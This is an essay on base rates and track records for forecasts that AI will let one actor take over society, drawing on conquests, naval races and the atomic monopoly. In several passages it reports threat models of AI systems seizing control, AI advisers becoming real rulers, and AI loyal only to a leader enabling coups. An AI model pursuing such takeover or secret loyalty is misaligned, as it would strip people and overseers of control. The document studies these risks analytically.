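# Forecasts that AI will let one actor take over society: base rates and track record

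## What the claim says and how a forecast is scored

For more than a century, people have forecast that a new technology would let one state, company or person dominate everyone else. They have said this about the atomic bomb, computers and nanotechnology, and many now say it about artificial intelligence. Some of these forecasts include a date and a probability, but many are vague claims with neither.

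*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that also ran in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, gives a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The ranges around it are wide, and the pseudonymous writer describes the estimates as a mix of gut feeling and a simple model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates.

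### Five claims in one

For a few people to end up in control of the future by way of a lead in AI, five things have to be true:

1. Someone gains a lead in AI over everyone else.
2. The lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
3. The holder can convert the lead into control over other people, some of whom will resist.
4. Someone in that position actually tries.
5. The control endures.

A lead is the distance between the front-runner and the next actor, measured either in capability or in the time the next actor needs to catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recently asked an audience of about a hundred people how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be once it had fully automated its own AI research. About 40% of them worked at frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the best available. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra*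 (2026) reports that the typical answer was about three months, and that the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, and this one addressed only the size of the lead, not whether anyone could take over a country in three months.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out both sides of the dispute over whether a lead would last. The first developer to automate AI research might use its systems to build better ones, which would then build better ones still, until nobody else could catch up. Or this feedback loop might be weak and die out, and rivals only a few months behind might start the same process themselves.

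Conversion is harder to reason about, because having very good AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of an army or a parliament. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials who could refuse. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, written for the team he leads at OpenAI, argues that autonomous weapons and an automated bureaucracy may end that dependence, and with it the bargain between states and their people. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, writes that the most capable subordinates are also the best placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to hire for loyalty and then govern badly. AI might let them watch their subordinates more closely, or do without them. Gunitsky seems to doubt that this will go smoothly, since he opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king merges himself with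 his whole capital to get rid of traitors, and his own dreams then begin to plot against him.

The 23% forecast already includes a judgement about whether an actor could turn a lead in AI into control of society. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because nonplus thinks the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and could stop it even if it were well ahead of everyone else.

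Forecasters seldom discuss separately whether a leader would attempt a takeover. A leader may not want to rule, and 80,000 Hours add that a would-be ruler who suspects his AI of having other goals may hold back for fear that it will turn on him. A takeover may also not last, because dictators die and foreign rivals can bring them down. 80,000 Hours argue that future AI systems could weaken both checks, since a government run by AI could keep pursuing a dead ruler's values, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. Strikes and uprisings would also lose their force once machines did the work and the fighting.

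The probability of takeover is the product of the probabilities of the five claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. If each step has a 50% probability, the total is about 3%. A total of 10% requires an average of about 63% per step, and a total of 23% requires about 75%. So a person can think every step is more likely than not and still think takeover is unlikely.

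This arithmetic covers only one route to takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats AI systems loyal only to an institution's leader as a separate risk factor, alongside exclusive access to the best systems. A president whose military AI obeys only him does not need a lead over rival developers. Multiplying the five steps therefore underestimates the total chance of takeover across all routes.

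A forecast can easily be right about the first claim and wrong about the rest. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world" (Associated Press, *Putin*, 2017). He went straight from a lead to lasting rule. If a country took the lead in AI, that alone would not show that it ruled anybody else.

### What counts as takeover

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Philosophers also distinguish power-over, the ability to make other people do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things (Bales 2024, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*). A lead in AI first gives its holder power-to, such as the ability to write software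 or design weapons that others cannot. Conversion means turning that capacity into power-over.

Takeover by one actor means that a person, small group, company or state gains control of a society, and others can no longer contest or reverse that control. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration similarly: AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. A government with a large majority does not meet the entrenchment condition if it can still lose the next election.

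"A society" may mean one country or the whole world, and a forecaster should say which. Soldiers have seized many countries, but nobody has ever controlled the world. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so an actor that seized one institution might still be far from full control.

Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead, technological and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. He used it in arguing that a single AI project might get ahead of all the others. The term describes a capacity, so an actor could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, in which case the first three claims would hold and the fourth would fail. Stead and Hobbs use the phrase more narrowly, for military and intelligence capabilities strong enough to neutralise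 an adversary's deterrent and defences. Some disagreements over who might gain such an advantage probably arise because people are using the term in these different senses.

High market share and ordinary inequality, however harsh, can resemble takeover but fall well short of it. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Such shares may give companies bargaining power over whole industries, but governments can still tax, regulate or break them up, and customers can pay somebody else to build an alternative. On inequality, 80,000 Hours puts the combined wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. But it also notes that no country earns more than a quarter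 of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

This claim is most likely to be confused with the claim that AI systems will take control for themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures on that danger in November 2026. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. In the lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance at roughly even if people build AI as fast as they can. Averaging his number with nonplus's would make no sense, because no human wins in the event he describes, and nonplus's estimate rules that event out by assuming that AI does what its controllers intend.

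People can hold one of these fears without the other. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers talk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown but calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger (quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the race to superhuman AI, has an ending for each fear. According to Qubit's summary, humanity loses control of its machines in one, while in the other a few executives and politicians hold more power than anyone in history.

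*New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the 80,000 Hours article, records two objections to the distinction. The first is that most scenarios would involve power-seeking by both humans and AI, so the two would be hard to tell apart at the time. The second is that either outcome would forfeit most of the value of the future. The first objection makes forecasts harder to score. If a president's AI advisers ran the country in his name, for example, it would be hard to decide which forecast had come true. The second concerns how bad the outcomes would be, which has no bearing on how likely either of them is.

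### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class.

Suppose a commuter's train has run late on 30 of the last 200 mornings. The base rate is 15%, which is a sensible forecast for tomorrow without further information. If it snows overnight, the commuter can use snowy mornings as the reference class instead. The train ran late on six of the ten snowy mornings, so the forecast rises to 60%, though it now rests on only ten cases. If the railway also brings in new trains tomorrow, the commuter has to judge, rather than calculate, whether the old mornings are still relevant.

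This problem is worse for forecasts of takeover because nobody has ever taken over the world. An observed rate of zero does not show that the chance is zero, especially with a technology that nobody has had before. People therefore use related classes, such as coups, dominant firms, or earlier technologies that were supposed to make one owner supreme. Each matches only part of the five-step chain. A coup involves an attempt and a conversion, but usually no technological lead. Dominant firms have held lasting leads, but have generally not turned them into rule over anybody.

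### Verdicts and scores

Someone might forecast that if a country builds a certain weapon by 1950, it will control its continent by 1960. There are five possible verdicts. The forecast *came true* if a country built the weapon by 1950 and had control by 1960. It *failed* if a country built the weapon in time but did not have control by 1960. If no country built the weapon by 1950, the verdict is *condition not met*, and the forecaster deserves neither credit nor blame. The forecast is *not yet due* if it is 1955 and the country has built the weapon but does not yet have control. It *cannot be checked* if the forecaster left out the dates and never explained "control".

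Putin's sentence cannot be checked, since it has no date and no test for who "the leader" is. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so they made their scenario as concrete and quantitative as they could. Christiano's even odds assume that developers build as fast as they can, so his forecast would not apply if governments slowed them down. The deadline for the 23% forecast has not yet passed.

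These verdicts suit flat claims. A probability needs a different treatment, because a forecaster who gives an event 23% has not failed when it does not happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Two forecasters who give the same event 10% and 23% would score as follows:

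| Forecast | Score if the event does not occur | Score if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.90² = 0.81 |
| 23% | 0.23² ≈ 0.053 | 0.77² ≈ 0.593 |

The rule rewards forecasters for giving their honest estimate. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. Over many forecasts, exaggerating or playing safe therefore makes the score worse on average.

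The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of who the better forecaster is. Suppose no takeover occurs. The 10% forecaster's score is better by a factor of about five, but that forecaster gave the non-event a probability of 0.90 and the 23% forecaster gave it 0.77, so the outcome favours the first by only 0.90/0.77, or about 1.17 to 1. An observer who began with no preference between them should now be about 54% confident in the lower number. Even if 23% were exactly right, the 10% forecaster would get the better score 77 times in 100. It would take fifteen independent non-events, with the same two forecasts each time, to favour the lower number by ten to one, and there are not fifteen independent chances at a takeover by superintelligence.

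The source of a probability therefore matters. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that probabilities carry no authority on their own, and that those for existential risk from AI, unlike almost every other numerical forecast people encounter, do not come from a validated model or method. The essay is about catastrophe in general, and it defends numerical forecasting. Its objection also applies to the 23%, much of which is gut feeling. A forecaster who states 23% has at least made a claim that others can compare with 10% and examine step by step.

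### From a yearly rate to a longer span

Historical base rates usually come per year, whereas forecasts about AI often cover decades or a century. To compare them, let h be the chance of the event in any one year. The chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − h, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, and so the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

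A 1% chance each year gives a 30-year chance of 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, a little less than the 30% from adding the yearly chances.

The formula assumes the same rate every year, which is doubtful for AI. A 23% chance spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 0.35% a year. If the whole 23% falls in the ten years after superintelligence arrives, the rate is about 2.6% a year in that decade and zero before it. The even spread gives a probability of about 97% that the next ten years pass without a takeover, so ten such years would count only slightly against it. They would not count against the forecast tied to superintelligence at all if superintelligence had still not arrived.

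## Technological dominance and forecasts of it before 1945

The past cases available for a base rate include a few in which a small group with better weapons came to rule a much larger society. In arguments about AI, people cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, offered them as an example of decisive strategic advantage. Others replied that the Spaniards owed their success to disease and local rebels. Kokotajlo argued for the comparison at length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), and readers again raised disease.

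### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and for a time ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants rose and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so at most one soldier in eighty was Spanish. The city fell after a three-month siege.

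According to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men and no native allies, surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, and captured the emperor Atahualpa. He collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, but still had Atahualpa killed. He then found allies, including some of the Inca generals, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but 190 Spaniards and their native allies held the city of Cuzco for a year against more than 100,000 men. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

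Kokotajlo argues against the view that nobody can take over the world without first being stronger than everyone else combined. The Spaniards were not, and he thinks their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many of them gave up steel armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He guesses that the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. They had practised conquest and diplomacy on strangers before, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, whereas Atahualpa had never met anyone like Pizarro.

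He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. He worries that an AI could take over in this way. In one version, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The conquistadors were people, though, so the precedent applies at least as well to a small human group.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Kokotajlo accepts that most of the fighters on the Spanish side were native, and puts their share of Cortés's army at 98%. The Spaniards still ended up in charge, since they later broke their treaties and ruled over friends and enemies alike. But their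 technological lead was not enough without many allies. In 1520 they fought the Aztecs in Tenochtitlán with far less native help, and lost. Their weapons brought them victory once a large part of Mexico had decided to fight on their side, probably without guessing what the Spaniards would do afterwards.

The contribution of smallpox is harder to determine. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) compares sixteenth-century texts in both languages to test a revisionist claim that the Mexican epidemic of 1520 was as mild as an ordinary European outbreak. McCaa rejects the claim and puts the death rate well above Europe's but below the one-half that some chroniclers reported. The disease arrived in the spring of 1520 and reached Tenochtitlán that autumn. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after a reign of eighty days. His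 young successor had no time to regain control of the subject towns, and Cortés won them over one by one. A veteran of the siege testified in the early 1540s that more than a quarter of the population had died and that this had shortened the war. He was claiming a reward for his own part in the victory, so he had little reason to exaggerate the effect of smallpox.

Hoffman gives several reasons to doubt that disease was decisive. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to make the siege long and bitter. The epidemic that supposedly set off the Inca civil war may not have been smallpox, which was unlikely to have reached Peru before Pizarro. Any invader from Asia or the Middle East would have had the same immunity, so disease cannot explain why Europeans in particular were the conquerors. That last argument helps answer Hoffman's question but is little help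 with Kokotajlo's, which is whether a small force can take over a healthy society.

Kokotajlo replies with a third conquest. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. The people there had long lived with Eurasian diseases, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. At Malacca his side was outnumbered nearly twenty to one. This shows that a small force could win without an epidemic. But Albuquerque wanted ports, and the great empires behind them stayed in power. The other two conquests, in which the invaders did take over empires, both involved epidemics.

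The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro show that a small group can take over a large society, but they are too few and too closely related to give a useful rate. Each man attacked one empire and conquered it, but counting only those two attempts leaves out the expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo reckons that another half dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and both Cortés and Pizarro nearly starved too. Pizarro had also learned from Cortés, so their successes were not independent.

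### European rule to 1914

The conquest of the Americas was part of a much larger European expansion. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick wrote that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and 84% in 1914. He took the figures from an earlier historian, David Fieldhouse, who gave no source for them. Hoffman recalculated the shares and got 83 to 84% for 1914. His figure for 1800 ranges from 36 to 51%, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia they actually controlled.

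These figures need care because they include Europe itself, about 8% of the total, and former colonies such as the United States that were already independent. They also combine the possessions of rival states. The largest of these, the British Empire, held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak. No single actor came close to ruling the world, but a few dozen governments and companies, including the East India Company, took over many separate societies.

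Headrick attributes the European conquests to industrial technology. Steamboats carried European troops up rivers that sailing ships could not use, and quinine kept more of them alive in malarial country. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns made the battles one-sided. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed at least 10,000 Sudanese soldiers in a morning and lost about 50 of its own men. Telegraph cables and railways helped the conquerors hold the territory they had taken.

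Hoffman objects that industry came too late to fully explain European conquest, because Europeans already held at least a third of the world's land in 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun outside Britain. He credits gunpowder weapons, together with the training, discipline and supply that made them effective. China invented gunpowder, and several Asian powers used it expertly, but Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that Europe pulled ahead because war among its rulers worked as a winner-take-all tournament.

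A simple version of such a contest shows the logic. Two rulers fight over a prize worth P. Going to war costs each of them a fixed sum b, and each then buys an amount of military effort z, at a price c per unit that is low for a ruler who can tax and borrow easily. Ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). If each makes the best reply to the other, their total effort is

P/(c₁ + c₂),

and ruler 1 can expect to gain

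P × (c₂/(c₁ + c₂))² − b.

If both rulers can raise money at the same cost, each expects to gain P/4 − b, where P is the value of the prize and b is the fixed cost of going to war. A ruler whose cost of raising money is three times his opponent's expects only P/16 − b, and will stay out of the war unless the prize is worth more than sixteen times the fixed cost. So rulers keep spending heavily on war when the prizes are large, money is cheap to raise and their opponents are about equally strong. Western Europe met these conditions for centuries, and its armies learned from the fighting.

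The same rivalry that put Europeans far ahead of everyone else therefore kept any one of them from getting far ahead of the rest.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the military part of this account. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that Europe's overseas expeditions lacked the innovations that defined European warfare. He thinks that before industrialisation Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to the powerful states they met. If Sharman is right, a modest lead got Europeans trading posts where the local state was strong, and most outright conquest in Asia and Africa became possible only with the much larger lead that Headrick describes. The dates fit this fairly well. Even on Hoffman's highest estimate of how much land Europeans controlled in 1800, they gained another third of the world's land by 1914.

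Much of this control did not last. Most of the remaining colonies in Asia and Africa became independent in the three decades after 1945.

### Leads between industrial rivals

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, suggests that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world at several points in the last 300 years. Using the chess rating system, he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had roughly a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910, which in chess means winning about nine games in ten. He says he is not a historian. The comparison covers only the fighting, and Germany, with a population of about 80 million, would still have had to govern well over a billion people.

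No country got thirty years ahead of the others. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers and emigrants evaded the bans. Samuel Slater, a cotton worker, memorized the design of the new spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789, and was soon building them in Rhode Island. Several countries stayed close to the leading edge of technology, and Kokotajlo notes that they kept each other in check.

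HMS *Dreadnought* is a good test of how long such a lead lasted, because the ship was a sudden improvement. The Royal Navy commissioned it in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship afloat. Germany laid down its reply, the *Nassau*, in the summer of 1907 and commissioned it in October 1909. The *Nassau* had smaller guns and still used piston engines, and Germany did not have a battleship with turbines in service until 1912. The British lead was therefore about three years for the basic type and nearly six for the whole design.

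Britain could not have conquered Germany with the *Dreadnought*, because battleships cannot occupy territory and Germany still had the strongest army in Europe. The new design also devalued Britain's large stock of older battleships, which made it easier for Germany to compete. The British government also did not want to use its naval superiority while it lasted. John Fisher, the admiral behind the *Dreadnought*, more than once proposed destroying the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, and Edward VII is said to have told him that he must be mad. Britain stayed ahead in numbers, with 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16 at Jutland in 1916. That lead was enough to blockade Germany, but the war went on for another two and a half years.

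In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it is very expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise themselves to use it. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits favours rich, established powers, while one that requires new careers, training and ideas about war can favour a newcomer, even over the inventor. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were using carriers much better. On this account, how fast rivals catch up depends on more than their access to the technology, and a leader can lose its advantage by adapting badly.

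In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become much harder to imitate since the *Dreadnought*. They think weapons are now so complex that a country cannot copy them from blueprints or stolen files, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from the experience of engineers and firms that have spent decades building earlier models. They compare Germany's quick answer to British battleships with China's long struggle to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China's J-20, which relied at first on Russian engines, followed in 2017, after a gap about four times as long as the one between the *Dreadnought* and the *Nassau*.

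Two cases cannot establish a trend, and stealth aircraft may be unusually hard to copy. Still, the argument counts against the claim that leads always close quickly. The United States had its first stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and its rivals went without one for 34 years. But a long lead in one kind of weapon can still fall far short of control. Russia and China had nuclear weapons throughout those years, and stealth aircraft did not let the United States rule either of them.

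### Forecasts made in advance

Historians know about the conquests because they happened, so judging forecasters requires looking at what people predicted beforehand, including predictions that failed. Three forecasts from the first half of the twentieth century are well known. The British geographer Halford Mackinder made one about railways in a 1904 lecture and in *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (1919), the Italian general Giulio Douhet made one about bombers in *The Command of the Air* (1921), and the novelist H. G. Wells made one about transport aircraft in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933).

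| Forecast | Date | Condition | Predicted result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackinder | 1904, 1919 | One power rules Eastern Europe and the Heartland | It commands Europe, Asia and Africa, and then the world | Failed |
| Douhet | 1921 | One side wins command of the air | It wins the war by bombing cities | Failed |
| Wells | 1933 | War and plague destroy the existing states | Airmen govern the world by 1978 | Condition not met |

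Mackinder's Heartland was the interior of Eurasia, roughly Russia and Central Asia, which no enemy navy could reach. Horsemen from this region had once terrorised Europe, but ships later gave the advantage to maritime powers. He expected railways to reverse this by letting a land power move armies and goods across the continent. He thought that power could then use the resources of all Eurasia to build a fleet that nobody could match. The Soviet Union met his condition from 1945 until 1989, since it held the Heartland and dominated most of Eastern Europe. But it never commanded western Europe or most of Africa, and it did not command China after the two countries quarrelled in the 1960s. A defender could reply that Mackinder gave no deadline and never defined "commands", but then nobody could check the forecast or use it as a warning.

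Douhet reasoned that bombers could fly over any army or fortress, and that the sky was too large to defend. A country should therefore destroy the enemy's air force at once, and then attack its cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas until the population demanded peace. Many people outside Italy came to similar conclusions. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Radar and fast fighters soon made defence much more practical, and in 1940 Germany failed to win command of the air over Britain. The Allies won command of the air over Germany by the spring of 1944. They bombed German cities on a huge scale, but Germany fought on for another year until armies overran it.

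Two facts count in Douhet's favour. The bombing of cities did not include the gas attacks he had assumed, and Japan surrendered without an invasion after months of firebombing. But Japan was also under naval blockade, the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it, and the United States had used the atomic bomb, which Douhet knew nothing about. Japan's surrender is therefore weak support for a theory about conventional bombing, and Germany's case is strong evidence against that theory.

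Wells wrote his forecast as a history book from the future. A world war begins in 1940 and lasts a decade, and an epidemic then destroys most of what remains of organised government. In 1965 the surviving airmen and technicians meet at Basra, in Iraq. They control the only working transport, and they use it to build a world government that tolerates no rivals and lasts until 2059. Wells missed the start of the war by only a few months. But governments came out of the real war stronger than before, and airmen kept taking orders from them. If the book is read as an unconditional prediction, it failed.

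None of the three forecasts included a probability, so they can't be given Brier scores. They also come from famous books rather than a random sample, and three forecasts are too few to establish a track record. Each was right that a technology would matter a great deal but wrong about how much dominance it would bring. Mackinder and Douhet in particular underrated what the other side could do in response.

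### Why some leads became control

The technological leads that turned into conquest were mostly very large. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron, horses or guns, and the Mahdist army at Omdurman charged machine guns. By contrast, Germany's *Nassau* was the same kind of ship as Britain's *Dreadnought*, only somewhat worse. Albuquerque is an intermediate case: his technology was only a little better than his enemies', and he gained much less than Cortés did.

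In the Americas, the Spanish also had the advantage of surprise, because the two sides had never met. Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because he had no reason to expect a kidnapping, and no one in Peru had seen a cavalry charge. This kind of surprise does not last long, and a few years later Manco Inca destroyed four Spanish columns. Britain and Germany could not surprise each other in this way. Their officers read the same journals and watched each other's shipyards, and German designers already knew about turbines.

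It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributed, because there are so few cases and the differences usually came together. Countries that had contact with Europe but started without modern industry help separate their effects. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), Hoffman counts China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as really the only places to have escaped European domination by 1914. Japan did so by building its own industrial base. It was badly behind when American warships arrived in 1853, and it bought its first modern ships and guns abroad. In 1905 it destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, and within a few years it was building its own dreadnoughts.

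Ethiopia bought weapons as well, but it did not industrialise. In 1896, at Adwa, a large Ethiopian army with imported rifles and artillery defeated an Italian invasion. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, none of which Ethiopia could make or buy in any quantity, and took the capital in seven months. Italy held the country for only five years, because Britain, a rival industrial power, helped the Ethiopians drive it out in 1941.

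## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This lead of about four years was similar to Britain's with the *Dreadnought*, but the advantage was much greater because a single American aircraft could destroy a city. The monopoly is a better test of forecasters than the cases before 1945 because many people predicted when it would end, and several writers forecast how it would affect world politics.

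### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

Vannevar Bush and James Conant directed American scientific research during the war. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they concluded in 1944 that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. In 1945 he told the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising on the bomb's use and on postwar atomic policy, that the Soviets would need twenty years.

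In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) estimated that other nations might overcome the American head start three or four years after the first demonstration of the bomb, and draw level in eight to ten. It reasoned that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and that the Soviet Union would probably find uranium because it covered a fifth of the world's land.

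Estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb multiplied after Hiroshima. According to the historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty if they worked in complete secrecy. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if they took until 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design at Los Alamos, wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called a bad guess.

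The best-known official forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb is the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that the agency started in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953, and that its analysts moved towards the later date as they studied the question. They repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

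| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast date of the first Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947 or 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Groves | 1945 | about 1965 | about 16 years too late |
| Franck committee | June 1945 | August 1948 to August 1949 | 0 to 1 year too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about October 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about December 1947 | nearly 2 years too early |
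| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | over 1 year too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |
| Compton | 1948 | 1952 or later | at least 2 years too late |

The Franck committee's forecast came closest. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. There were so many forecasts, ranging from two years to twenty, that one was likely to be about right, so the committee's accuracy alone is weak evidence of skill. But its reasons also held up, since Soviet physicists were good enough to build a bomb and the country had usable uranium.

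Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. Bush and Conant were exceptions, because they knew nearly as much as anyone and were off by only a year or two. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid to late 1950s and that only the Air Force got the date right. The Air Force may have been right partly out of self-interest. It was the main service for delivering atomic bombs, so an early Soviet bomb would make it more important. Gordin suspects that the Navy preferred a late date for a similar reason.

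### Why most forecasters expected a longer monopoly

Groves knew that an Anglo-American purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. (Marginal Revolution puts 40% of known reserves inside the Soviet Union, but that figure can hardly describe the same moment and may include deposits found later.) The Soviets had to work with ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium, and the shortage slowed them down. But the CIA's analysts treated prewar geological surveys as a firm limit on what the Soviets could build, even after they received evidence against it.

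According to Steury, a chemical engineer reported in the winter of 1946–47 that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making about 30 tons of very pure calcium a month and sending it to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. American analysts recognized that this suggested two large reactors. But they thought the known uranium reserves could not support such a project, and concluded that it must be going badly. When they raised their estimate of the reserves in 1948, they increased the number of bombs they expected but did not change their expected date for the first one. Even then, they expected at most 50 Soviet bombs by 1955, whereas outside researchers later put the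 number at about 200.

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project also shortened the monopoly. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying, yet Gordin says he seems not to have allowed for it at all. As late as 1950, the CIA believed that the spying had not helped the Soviets. According to Lobner, the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, the forecasts by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would have been about right without the spies. The CIA would still have predicted the bomb at least a year too late, and Groves well over a decade too late.

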